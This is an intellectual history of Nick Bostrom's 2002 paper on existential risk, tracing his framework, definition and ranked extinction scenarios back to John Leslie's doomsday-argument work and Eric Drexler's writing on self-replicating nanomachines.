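# Where the 2002 Concept of Existential Risk Came From

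## The 2002 paper and the sources it names

An existential risk is a danger that could end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term that meaning in *Existential Risks*, published on 1 March 2002 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, when he was in the philosophy department at Yale. *Existential Risks* defines the term, sorts disasters into four classes, ranks ways humanity might die out, and offers some policy advice. Several of the hazards had already been written about, and Bostrom openly drew on that work, citing 104 works and thanking nineteen people by name. Tracing the concept's origins has to start with those names, but their significance is hard to see without understanding the framework.

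### The grid

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* begins with three measures of how serious a risk is. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare. Probability is the best current subjective estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Bostrom plots scope against intensity in a six-cell grid and puts an example in five of the cells.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
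|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |

The "endurable" category includes disasters as severe as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom's "terminal" category includes harms that victims survive but that take away their chance of the sort of life they hoped for. For a single person, he counts a lifetime prison sentence and permanent severe brain injury as terminal, and for a people he counts permanent enslavement.

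The cell marked X is for risks that are both global and terminal, which he calls existential. Since "terminal" covers ruined lives as well as ended ones, an existential disaster could in principle leave everybody alive.

The grid has no axis for probability, but Bostrom's subjective reading of probability affects which risks count as existential. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk. He reasons that people have to act on what they know at the time, and nobody then could give the outcome a probability of zero. He applies the same standard to nuclear war, which qualifies if we can't be sure that some of us would survive.

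### The definition

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most of these words either widen or narrow the definition.

"Earth-originating intelligent life" covers more than *Homo sapiens*. It would include our enhanced descendants and perhaps minds running on computers. Bostrom isn't very consistent about this. Right after the definition he writes that in an existential risk "humankind as a whole is imperiled", and his list of extinctions includes a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) wiping out humanity, although such a machine would itself seem to be Earth-originating intelligence that survived. Whether such a replacement would be a disaster is one of the main disputes among the people he drew on.

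The word "permanently" excludes any disaster from which humanity could recover. A worldwide dark age is endurable if it ends. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the cities hit, but Bostrom doesn't class it as existential because it wouldn't permanently thwart humankind's potential. He gives no number for "drastically", and comes closest when he describes outcomes that realize only a "minuscule degree" of what humanity could have achieved.

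The definition depends most on the word "potential", which Bostrom never defines directly. He explains it through posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater physical and intellectual capacities and much longer lives than ours. It follows that if humanity stayed as it is, however peaceful and contented, it would have suffered an existential disaster. Bostrom accepts this, saying that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be nil, because failing to develop a technological civilization is itself one of the disasters. The definition includes no argument that becoming posthuman is valuable, and a reader who sees nothing especially good in it has little reason to agree.

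Treating extinction as a disaster also involves a value judgement, though a less contentious one. Bostrom points out that he assumes being alive is not worse than never existing. If Schopenhauer was right to think otherwise, voluntary extinction would be no disaster.

### Four classes of disaster

A *bang* is the sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, whether accidental or deliberate. One example is a virus that a terrorist engineers to have a long latency and high mortality.

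In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never becomes posthuman. For example, if civilization collapsed after using up the coal, oil and minerals that are easy to reach, the survivors might be unable to regain present technology, let alone go past it.

In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow slice of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom's first example is an upload, a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that emulates it. The upload improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at making further improvements. If this happens fast enough, it becomes far more intelligent than everybody else. It could then stop others from uploading, and the future would reflect the preferences of a single egoist.

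In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization arises but then gradually loses the things we value. In an appendix, Bostrom describes in eleven steps how evolution might cause this. Uploads and machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly, so selection works much faster among them than among animals. Those who spend some resources on unproductive pursuits, whom he calls "hobbyists", lose out to those who spend everything on competing. The pursuits that disappear may be the ones that made life worth living, and the activities that replace them need not involve consciousness. Taxing the non-hobbyists would help only if no rival society could refuse to do the same. The remedy may therefore require a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organization, which could be a democratic world government.

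The borders between classes are somewhat loose. Badly programmed superintelligence appears among both the bangs and the shrieks, depending on what it does with its power. In a note, Bostrom wonders whether a superintelligence that merely held humanity back forever could be a "whimper", but he attaches the note to his list of crunches, so he probably meant "crunch".

Crunches seem to Bostrom much less probable than bangs, and he gives shrieks "substantial probability". He thinks it would be misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he calls this a subjective opinion and doesn't derive it from anything. Because the stakes are so large, he proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

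### The eleven bangs

Bostrom ranks the bangs roughly by how probable he thinks each is to cause extinction, and offers the order as a basis for discussion.

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of structures to atomic precision with molecular machines. Somebody might use it to release robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and eat or poison the biosphere.
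2. Nuclear holocaust, whether through the blast and its climatic effects or through a collapse from which the survivors die out.
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living without knowing it.
4. Badly programmed superintelligence. A machine with the task of solving a mathematical problem might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device.
5. A genetically engineered biological agent. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus for mice had recently made, by accident, a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.
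6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or "gray goo": replicators that run out of control without anyone intending it.
7. Something unforeseen.
8. Physics disasters, such as an accelerator experiment that destabilizes the vacuum.
9. Naturally occurring disease.
10. Asteroid or comet impact, probably by a body at least one kilometre across.
11. Runaway global warming, on the model of Venus.

Bostrom ranks natural dangers low. Disease and asteroid impacts are ninth and tenth on his list, and he leaves out supervolcanoes and supernovae because he considers them too unlikely to wipe out humanity. He thinks a danger nobody has yet imagined is more likely to do so than an asteroid.

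Nanotechnology appears twice because Bostrom treats malice and accident as separate problems. Engineers can guard against accidents, for instance by making replicators depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild. Such precautions are useless against a deliberate attacker, and Bostrom expects a destructive replicator to be easier to build than a worldwide defence against it. He therefore ranks malice first and accident sixth, although he adds that an arms race could push states into military designs that carry a serious risk of accident.

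### From a talk to an article

Nanotechnology's high place is less surprising given the paper's first audience. Bostrom presented an earlier version in April 2001 in Palo Alto, California, to a special interest group at a gathering of the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had brought molecular nanotechnology to public attention in the 1980s, chaired the institute. The programme published by the Foresight Institute (2001) lists Drexler giving "The Big Picture" on nanotechnology on both main days. It also lists evening meetings for groups called SingularityWatch and Singularity Institute, both named after the idea that greater-than-human intelligence will make the future unpredictable. The programme doesn't name Bostrom, so it doesn't show which group heard him.

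The only record of the talk's title is a much later listing, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015). Bostrom went on to direct the institute, which was at Oxford. If the listing is right, he had all four class names by April 2001. However, it dates from December 2015, and it places the gathering at Stanford University, while the rooms in Foresight's programme (a ballroom foyer, St. Tropez, Bacchus) sound more like a hotel's. Even if the venue is wrong, that casts little doubt on the title, which is specific enough that somebody probably copied it from an older list of talks.

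The written evidence from 2001 is firmer. On 12 May, three weeks after the gathering, Bostrom (2001), in *Existential Risks*, told the extropians' mailing list that he had a "presentable version" of the paper. The extropians were technological optimists who wanted to push past human biological limits. He added that he would give the paper again at a conference in Berlin. Prengel (2001), in *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin*, had advertised the event as the fourth European conference on transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed those limits. So within about two months Bostrom had presented, or planned to present, the same material to nanotechnologists, extropians and European transhumanists.

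Bostrom also wrote to the nanotechnologists again, in an undated notice on Foresight's website titled *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. He describes a "beefed-up version" of his talk, asks for comments and wonders whether it might become a Foresight white paper. He says that destructive uses of nanotechnology receive particular attention. They still do in the journal text, where the longest policy example concerns a laboratory that has just built the first general-purpose molecular assembler. Perhaps Bostrom believed that nanotechnology was the greatest danger, or perhaps he dwelt on it because of his audience. Both explanations could be true, and the documents don't show which is.

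The Foresight notice describes existential risks as ways in which humankind could go extinct or permanently lose its potential. In the May abstract, they threaten "the survival of intelligent life" or the potential of "human civilization". In the 2002 definition, both extinction and lost potential concern Earth-originating intelligent life. Extinction and lost potential were therefore already paired by May 2001. The shift from humankind to something wider may have come later, but notices and abstracts are loosely worded, so the difference in phrasing is weak evidence of a change of mind.

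In a note on defence budgets, Bostrom says he wrote the passage before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He must have written the note after them, so he was still adding to the text that autumn or winter.

Many readers now know the paper from Bostrom's site. The web version of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) keeps the original definition, classes and order of the bangs. Bostrom has replaced "Death" in the grid with a fatal car crash and corrected the yield of the Hiroshima bomb from 2 kilotons to about 16. The change most likely to mislead a historian is the affiliation, which is now Oxford, although he wrote the paper at Yale.

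### What the citations and thanks can prove

A citation is evidence that the author knew a work by the time of publication and connected it with a particular point. Whether it shows more than that depends on the sentence around it. Bostrom reports an argument that molecular manufacturing would make arms races and crises more unstable than nuclear weapons did, and he cites a 2000 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, a writer on nanotechnology and international security, so the source of the argument is clear. In the entry on superintelligence, he cites seven works for a single phrase, including books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and an essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. He evidently knew this literature, but we can't tell from the citation which author gave him which idea.

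The paper's 104 references give a rough picture of Bostrom's reading. Fifteen are his own work, alone or with others. The economist Robin Hanson comes next with eight, two of them co-written. Drexler, Moravec and Robert Freitas, a specialist in medical nanotechnology, have three each. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie has only two, which understates his importance, because Bostrom refers to Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) in six places, on subjects as different as plutonium stocks and the ethics of extinction.

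Two notes come closer to acknowledging sources. In the note to his list of bangs, Bostrom refers readers to the first two chapters of Leslie's "excellent book" for a fuller discussion of some of the hazards, and to a list of twenty ways the world could end that *Discover* printed in October 2000. He adds that the recent controversy around Bill Joy had drawn attention to some of the issues. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had published a warning about new technologies in *Wired* in April 2000. Bostrom doesn't say that he took his list from any of these sources.

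In the other note, Bostrom credits two inspirations for the names of the classes, T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and the title of the philosopher John Earman's book *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks* (1995). Eliot's lines contain two of the names, and Earman's title contains all four. Earman's book is about singularities in general relativity, though, so Bostrom is acknowledging that he borrowed only the words.

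Bostrom thanks thirteen people for comments, including Leslie, Hanson, Freitas and Gubrud, all of whom he also cites. This is better evidence of contact than a citation alone, because it means these four responded to his work as well as supplying some of its material. But the list doesn't show what each of them said or whether Bostrom took their advice. Another of the thirteen is Brian Atkins, presumably the man who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, though the paper gives only his name. Bostrom thanks a separate group of six, including Joy, for discussions.

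How he came to talk to Joy is unclear. They may have met through Foresight. *A coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, an announcement that Grigg (2000) passed on to the extropians, lists both Drexler and Joy for the May 2000 gathering. The listing connects Joy to Foresight a year before Bostrom's talk, but it doesn't show that the two men met.

Earlier texts can rule out later influences, since an idea already present in the message of 12 May 2001 can't derive from anything that appeared afterwards. Later recollections are the only place to look for motives that an author didn't write down at the time, but he recalls them knowing what became of the idea. Some later statements don't help with origins. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) records a 2006 talk in which Bostrom again introduced risk in terms of scope and intensity, so he had kept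 the grid, but the talk doesn't show where he got it.

Bostrom's reference list includes nothing by the astronomer Carl Sagan or the philosopher Derek Parfit, both of whom had argued in the 1980s that human extinction would mean losing much more than the lives of those who died. He may not have read them, or he may have read them and not thought to cite them. The paper itself doesn't show that any similarity between their arguments and his came from their influence.

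## John Leslie: human extinction as a question for philosophy

Bostrom referred his readers to one philosopher, John Leslie, for the ethics of human extinction. Leslie, a professor at the University of Guelph in Ontario, had been writing about the subject since at least 1983, and in March 1996 he published *The End of the World*. In it he surveys the ways humanity might die out, defends a statistical argument that we underestimate the danger, and explains why extinction would be a tragedy. He uses the survey to make a first estimate of the risk, then raises it on the basis of the statistical argument. He discusses the ethics because many philosophers of his day saw nothing wrong with extinction in itself, and he counted their views among the threats.

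### The survey of threats

Routledge advertised *The End of the World* as the first comprehensive survey of possible catastrophes, though *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) identifies Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) as the first book on the subject. Leslie did cover a very wide range of catastrophes. Bracewell (1996) reproduced his list in *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book for *Times Higher Education*.

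| Leslie's group | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Already well recognised | Nuclear war; biological war; chemical war; destruction of the ozone layer; greenhouse warming; poisoning by pollution; disease |
| Often unrecognised, natural | Volcanic eruptions; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge astronomical explosions; breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
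| Often unrecognised, man-made | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of some other vital technology; a new big bang in a laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition; annihilation by extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| From philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

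Leslie means the last row seriously. Negative utilitarians think morality is about reducing suffering, and an empty world contains no suffering. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both act selfishly. People who reason that way about weapons or pollution could destroy themselves without making a logical error.

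A few weeks before the book appeared, *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996) explained the main dangers to general readers. The Soviet Union had collapsed, but its bombs still existed, and Leslie thought the danger of accidental nuclear war might be higher than ever. Gene splicing allowed people to develop essentially new diseases and spread them as aerosols. An aggressor could vaccinate its own population first, but the vaccine might not work. *'Doom soon' scenarios* (Leslie, 2002) later named biological warfare as the most likely cause of early extinction, partly because a single bottle of tiny beads could now yield as much virus as a large factory once did.

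In his environmental scenarios, damage causes further damage. Warming releases methane from the land and the continental shelves, and this causes more warming because methane is, molecule for molecule, some 30 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide. Loss of the ozone layer would expose all living things to ultraviolet light, and he worried especially about the phytoplankton in the oceans. He complained that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had rejected worst-case estimates to reach a consensus. He also claimed that numerous climatologists saw a large chance of a runaway greenhouse effect if emissions didn't fall, but he named none of them. Bostrom was much less worried, and put runaway warming last in his list of "bangs".

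Leslie's example for disease was myxomatosis, which killed all but two of every thousand infected rabbits when it first arrived in Australia. He asked whether something similar might hit humans, and how lucky we were that AIDS doesn't spread by coughing, the way a related virus in sheep does.

Two of the stranger dangers involve particle accelerators. In one, an experiment might create a lump of quark matter that turned everything it touched into more quark matter until it had consumed the Earth. Most physicists expected such a lump to repel ordinary matter. Some also argued that cosmic rays would already have caused the disaster if it were possible. Leslie replied that cosmic rays would make only minuscule lumps high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they met enough matter to grow.

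The other accelerator disaster is vacuum decay. Physicists suspect that fields fill all of space, and one of them might be like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. A violent enough shove would send the ball down into the valley. If an experiment did this to the field in one tiny region, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Leslie didn't think this was imminent. In 2002 he estimated that colliding cosmic rays reached energy densities perhaps several million times higher than those in existing accelerators. But he wanted somebody to enforce caution, because it might take an experiment to show whether the danger was real.

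Genetic engineers might accidentally produce a "green scum" that choked out all other life, and nanotechnologists might do the same with gray goo. Leslie thought gray goo was probably two or three centuries away. He thought computers were a nearer threat. They already controlled nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might fail catastrophically, and some researchers hoped that intelligent machines would one day replace people altogether.

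Reviewers had doubts about parts of the survey. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, a critical notice in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, prints a reply from Leslie about computer failure, so he seems to have challenged him on it. Leslie cited a press report of extreme forecasts that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash at the millennium and paralyse whole societies. This was a poor defence even at the time, because paralysing whole societies falls far short of human extinction.

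Other entries may also describe catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Bracewell wondered whether people in thinly populated regions would survive even very bad pollution. Leslie answered that some of its effects are global, which is reasonable for the ozone layer but less convincing for poisoned rivers. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, called the book "a bit of a mess" and said it piled up disasters regardless of how plausible they were.

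Reilly also reports Leslie's claim that humanity would be extinct by 2400 if every country had Germany's birth rate. That date looks too early, because even if each generation were 60 per cent as large as the one before, several million people would still be alive after four centuries.

### The doomsday argument

Leslie accepted rough estimates because he thought the survey was only part of the evidence. He also relied on the doomsday argument, which uses our place in the sequence of all humans to raise the probability of early extinction.

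The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but kept fairly quiet about it. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Leslie heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 became the first to set it out clearly in print. The astrophysicist Richard Gott discovered a version independently and published it in 1993.

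Leslie illustrates this reasoning with a lottery, in an example Reilly describes. You think there is a 98 per cent chance that 1,000 people have entered and a 2 per cent chance that only 10 have. Your ticket is then among the first three drawn. The chance of this was 3 in 10 with 10 tickets and 3 in 1,000 with 1,000 tickets, so it was a hundred times more likely in the small lottery. That multiplies the odds on the small lottery by a hundred, from 2:98 to 200:98, so the probability that only 10 people entered is now 67 per cent.

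The doomsday argument treats your birth like a ticket drawn at random. Bostrom works through an example with two hypotheses about how many humans will ever have lived.

1. *The hypotheses.* Either humanity dies out early, after 200 billion people have lived, or it lasts much longer and the total is 200 trillion. For simplicity, we ignore all other totals.
2. *The prior.* Having considered nuclear war, disease and the rest, you give early doom a probability of 5 per cent and the long future 95 per cent.
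3. *The evidence.* About 60 billion people were born before you, so you're roughly the 60 billionth human.
4. *The likelihoods.* If you are equally likely to be any of the humans who ever live, your chance of having exactly this position is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. The ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of early doom.
5. *The posterior.* The odds on early doom go from 5 to 95 up to 5,000 to 95, which is a probability of about 98 per cent.

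This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, and nobody disputes the arithmetic. The controversial part is the "if" in step 4, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. It holds that you should reason as though you were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable group, called the reference class. Leslie put it less formally, saying that without evidence to the contrary, we should think of our position as fairly typical rather than highly untypical. About a tenth of all the humans who have ever been born are alive now, so we would have lived at an ordinary time if humanity ended soon, but would be among a tiny fraction at the very beginning if it colonized the galaxy.

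An obvious objection is that an ancient Roman could have made the same argument and would have been wrong. Leslie agrees, but says the Roman would have been misled because he really was unusually early. A good method can give the wrong answer to the few people in unusual positions. In his 1996 essay he imagines 100,000 technological civilizations, one of which must be the first. If the members of every civilization believed theirs was the first, only about one in 100,000 would be right.

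Bracewell complained that no observation could refute this sort of theory. His criticism applies better to Carter's anthropic principle, the idea that we can only observe conditions that allow observers to exist, than to the doomsday argument. If humanity spread across the galaxy, people would know the prediction of early doom had been wrong.

A more serious reply uses the fact that you exist. As *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* sets it out, somebody who knew only that they were human, and not when they lived, should already favour the long future by a factor of a thousand. Learning your birth rank then favours early doom by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and you are back at 5 per cent. But the same reasoning would favour any theory that implied more observers, however little other evidence it had. Philosophers were therefore still divided when Leslie's book appeared.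 In his notes, Smith cites papers by Dennis Dieks and William Eckhardt on the argument, and a review in which Antony Flew called it "manifestly valid".

### Gott's shortcut

Gott reached a similar conclusion without any prior. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95 per cent chance that between 2.5 and 97.5 per cent of that existence has passed. If 2.5 per cent has passed, the time left is 39 times the time elapsed, and if 97.5 per cent has passed, it is one thirty-ninth. Gott applied this to the Berlin Wall, which he had first seen in 1969, when it was about eight years old. By his rule, there was a 95 per cent chance that it would last between about ten weeks and 312 more years. It fell twenty years after his visit.

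Gott applies the rule to humanity by measuring time in births instead of years. With 60 billion births so far, he calculates a 95 per cent chance that there will be between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. He puts the probability that we will colonize the galaxy at about one in a billion.

Bostrom thinks Gott's version is wrong because it ignores everything else we know. Someone about to blow up Stonehenge that night would be foolish to predict its future from its age. We know a good deal about bombs, viruses and asteroids, and a sensible estimate of humanity's future has to include that knowledge. Leslie needed the survey because his version does include it.

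### From 5 per cent to 40, or 30

In his February 1996 essay, Leslie says he was first inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, but the doomsday argument made him raise this to 40 per cent. That increase multiplies the odds by about 13, compared with about 1,000 in Bostrom's example, where the same prior rose to 98 per cent. Leslie doesn't give a calculation in the essay.

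The book has a different figure. Bracewell quotes Leslie as putting the chance of surviving the next five centuries "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of at least 30 per cent. Leslie had told Smith privately that the 30 per cent took the doomsday argument into account and that his estimate without it was 5 per cent. He also said his reason for not making the figure higher was that he thought the universe might well be indeterministic to a significant extent.

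In the lottery, the number of tickets in the urn is settled before anybody draws one, so a draw can tell you something about it. But if the future is not yet determined, there may not yet be any fact about how many humans will ever live, in which case your birth rank can't be evidence about that number. Leslie thought this weakened the argument without destroying it, and he held that view for years. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, mentions a weakened form of the argument for a world that is probably indeterministic. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, says that in such a world the argument may not lead to a strongly pessimistic conclusion.

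Indeterminism may also explain why he stopped at 40 per cent in the essay, although he doesn't mention it there. Nor does he explain why the two figures differ, even though he published them within about a month of each other. The ten-point gap probably doesn't mean much, since both figures rest on an original 5 per cent that he called a "guesstimate" and on an argument he only half accepted.

Leslie discusses many separate dangers but never combines them, on the grounds that the total risk "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell objected that actuaries routinely combine several risks of death into a single expectation of life. If ten independent dangers each had a 1 per cent chance of killing us, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 minus 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 9.6 per cent. Bracewell was right about the mathematics, but the calculation might not have helped,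 since Leslie had no reliable figures for most of the dangers and many of them aren't independent. Leslie thought, for example, that a collapsing environment would make war more tempting.

He didn't mean any of this as a prophecy. The doomsday argument raises whatever probability of extinction you start with, and people can lower that starting probability by reducing the dangers. He also thought the risk was concentrated in the near future. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* quotes a later edition of the book, in which Leslie calls the next century and a half "a period of grave danger". He thought that if humanity got through it, we would have an excellent chance of surviving for many further millennia.

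### Whether anybody loses if nobody is born

Since 1983, Leslie had opposed the view that extinction harms nobody beyond those who die in it. If that view were right, even a 40 per cent risk of extinction would matter much less. Many philosophers held it, and they had a reasonable case. A person who dies loses the rest of their life, but when somebody is never conceived, there is no person to lose anything. If every wrong has to wrong somebody, a generation that freely decided to have no children would be doing nothing wrong by the people it failed to create. *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* (Leslie, 1983) argues against this view, and also against pessimists who think that an empty Earth would be better because living can be nasty.

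One of Leslie's arguments is about population size. If the number of people doubled while the proportions of happy and unhappy people stayed the same, a theory that values only average happiness would give no reason to prefer the larger population. Leslie regards this as a fatal defect. He adds that John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would agree to under fair conditions, couldn't use the point against his utilitarian rivals, because his own theory had the same gap. Reilly explains that this matters for extinction because a theory that can't settle whether two happy people are better than one may also be unable to settle whether some are better than none.

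This works well against people who feel that more good lives would be better. It won't move someone like the philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Leslie cites for his indifference to happy people who are merely possible. Narveson can accept that doubling the population would bring no moral gain and deny that this is a defect in his view. Leslie's own position is also awkward, because if it's good to add happy people, we seem to have some reason to keep adding them even when this makes life slightly worse for everyone else.

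Leslie had a deeper reason for thinking that value doesn't require a beneficiary. Reilly describes him as a neoplatonist who believes in God and in objective value, and one of Leslie's early papers is titled "The Theory that the World Exists Because it Should". If goodness could explain why the universe exists, it couldn't depend on there already being people to benefit from it. Few readers would accept this metaphysics, but they can still worry about extinction if they think a world can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular.

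Leslie thought the dispute had practical consequences. A leader whose country has suffered a nuclear attack has less reason not to strike back if the survivors' descendants count for nothing. In 1996 he wrote that philosophers who denied that possible people have a right to be born would be yet another threat to our survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

Later writers treat Leslie as a standard source for the view that extinction is bad mainly because of the future that would be lost. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, cite him alongside Bostrom for the claim that the value of future lives vastly outweighs extinction's other bad effects.

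### What Bostrom took and what he refused

Bostrom knew about Leslie's book well before he wrote about existential risk. On 12 August 1998, when he was at the London School of Economics, somebody on the extropians' mailing list recommended it as scary reading. Bostrom (1998) replied in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"* that the doomsday argument was probably the most important thing to have happened in philosophy for a long time, that every self-respecting transhumanist ought to have an opinion on it, and that he was researching it himself. So he came to the subject of extinction at least partly through Leslie's argument, almost three years before his talk in Palo Alto.

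In the 2002 paper, Bostrom gives no argument for his assumption that being alive is no worse than never existing, and refers readers to Leslie's fourth chapter for more on the ethics of extinction. Leslie argues for the assumption, but his argument supports only part of what Bostrom needs. If we should regret extinction because it would prevent all future good lives, we should also regret a permanent collapse that would prevent most of them. But this reasoning doesn't show that a large and happy population of ordinary humans would be a disaster merely because it never became posthuman.

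The doomsday argument was what first excited Bostrom, but he refuses to use it. He writes in the paper that it may be sound in theory but that some of the conditions for applying it, which he doesn't specify there, "are in fact not satisfied" in our case. In *The Doomsday Argument* he says more bluntly that he thinks it ultimately fails, although he insists that most of the quick refutations are no good.

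His main worry is the reference class. The argument treats you as a random member of some group, and the answer depends on the group. Leslie replied that you may choose whichever group interests you. If an urn holds balls in various shades, you can ask how many are red wherever you draw the line between red and orange, as long as you draw it somewhere. In the same way, you can ask about the future of humans with two arms, or include three-armed descendants with godlike intelligence.

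Bostrom shows that this freedom leads to nonsense. If you count yourself among everybody born either on your birthday or after 2002, and people go on having children, you'll soon be improbably early in that group, so you should expect humanity to die out within months. Leslie answered, crediting Carter, that a strange group should come with a suitably tiny prior. But Bostrom points out that you can't adjust your prior to rescue the argument. Suppose you think there is a 25 per cent chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100, and you're sure that people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will last exactly as long as humanity does. You could count yourself among all humans, or only among those who know who discovered it. The event and the prior are the same, but the two groups give different answers.

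He also thinks the comparison with an urn fails. When you draw a ball, you can imagine the moment before you look at its number and ask what you would have expected then. Nobody has ever been in that position about their own place in history. Bostrom tries to invent a suitable case by adding a million alien species, so that you don't know your place among all observers. That doesn't help, because you would still know that you were about the 60 billionth human. So anyone who doesn't already find the self-sampling assumption convincing is free to reject it.

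The condition Bostrom had in mind in the 2002 paper may have been the "no-outsider requirement", which he introduces in his criticism of Gott. If you could have visited Berlin before the Wall went up or after it came down, finding it still standing is some evidence that it lasts a long time. By the same reasoning, if you might have been an alien, finding that you're human is some evidence that there are a lot of humans, and so that humanity has a long future, which counts against the doomsday argument.

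Bostrom does not accept Leslie's reason for caution because, as he says in a note, he doesn't agree that indeterminism would seriously weaken the argument. He therefore couldn't take a halfway position like Leslie's. He also points out that even if the argument worked, it might only show that humans will turn into posthumans before vastly more humans have been born. If posthumans are in a different reference class, a small total number of humans is compatible with a very long future.

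Bostrom's minimum of 25 per cent for existential disaster doesn't depend on the doomsday argument. He describes two ways to make an estimate. The direct way is to give each disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. Strictly, this works only if no two disasters can both happen. He ranks the disasters but never assigns them probabilities, so he doesn't complete the calculation.

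The indirect way uses general facts about our situation. He concludes that we can learn little for now from the absence of visible aliens. He argues that our survival so far is weak evidence that we're safe, because a species that had died out wouldn't be around to notice. He says his own simulation argument narrows the range of hopeful futures. He also suspects that films and novels make us underrate sudden extinction, because it makes a bad story. He doesn't show how much each point counts towards his figure. He adds that the best estimate may be considerably higher and that even 1 per cent would deserve serious attention.

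The two men's figures look closer than they are.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Without the doomsday argument | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, essay of February 1996 | Human extinction | 500 years | 5% | 40% |
| Leslie, book of 1996 | Human extinction | 500 years | 5% | 30% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Any existential disaster | None stated | At least 25% | Not used |

Leslie gives a best guess about extinction within a fixed period. Bostrom gives a minimum for a wider class of disasters, including some that everybody survives, and sets no deadline. Part of the difference between Leslie's 5 per cent and Bostrom's 25 per cent must come from that wider scope. Leslie's number also rose when he considered a longer period. In October 2002 he estimated that, before allowing for Carter's argument, humans had about an 80 per cent chance of surviving for millions of years, which leaves about a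 20 per cent chance of extinction.

But Leslie and Bostrom also ranked the dangers differently. Leslie had put gray goo two or three centuries away and thought computers a more pressing problem. Bostrom placed the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list, above nuclear war.

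## Eric Drexler and the nanotechnologists: self-copying machines

Bostrom ranked nanotechnology above nuclear war because he accepted an argument that engineers had been developing for fifteen years. The argument began with Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which Bostrom cites in six places, as often as Leslie's book. Others took up Drexler's claims. Robert Freitas calculated how quickly self-copying machines could destroy the biosphere, Mark Gubrud considered how they would affect relations between armed states, and the Foresight Institute drew up rules for building them safely. No one had built such a machine, and some chemists thought it would never happen.

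### Assemblers and replicators

Living cells already contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Proteins have drawbacks as an engineering material. *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a revised edition of Drexler's book, describes protein machines as lumpy, because they contain so few atoms, and unusually flexible, because many of their bonds can bend or rotate. Drexler expected engineers to start with specially designed proteins and use them to make stiffer and more capable machines.

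Drexler envisioned a machine called an assembler. It would hold a reactive molecule against a workpiece so that a chemical bond formed only at a chosen point, then repeat the process with the next molecule. Given instructions, raw materials and energy, assemblers could build almost anything that the laws of nature permit. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter of a popular book that Drexler and two colleagues published in 1991, describes an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging arms, but a million times smaller and working a million times faster.

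An assembler is an arrangement of atoms, so one assembler could build another. Anything that copies itself, whether a machine or a bacterium, is a replicator. In his chapter "Engines of Destruction", Drexler considers what might happen if an artificial replicator got loose.

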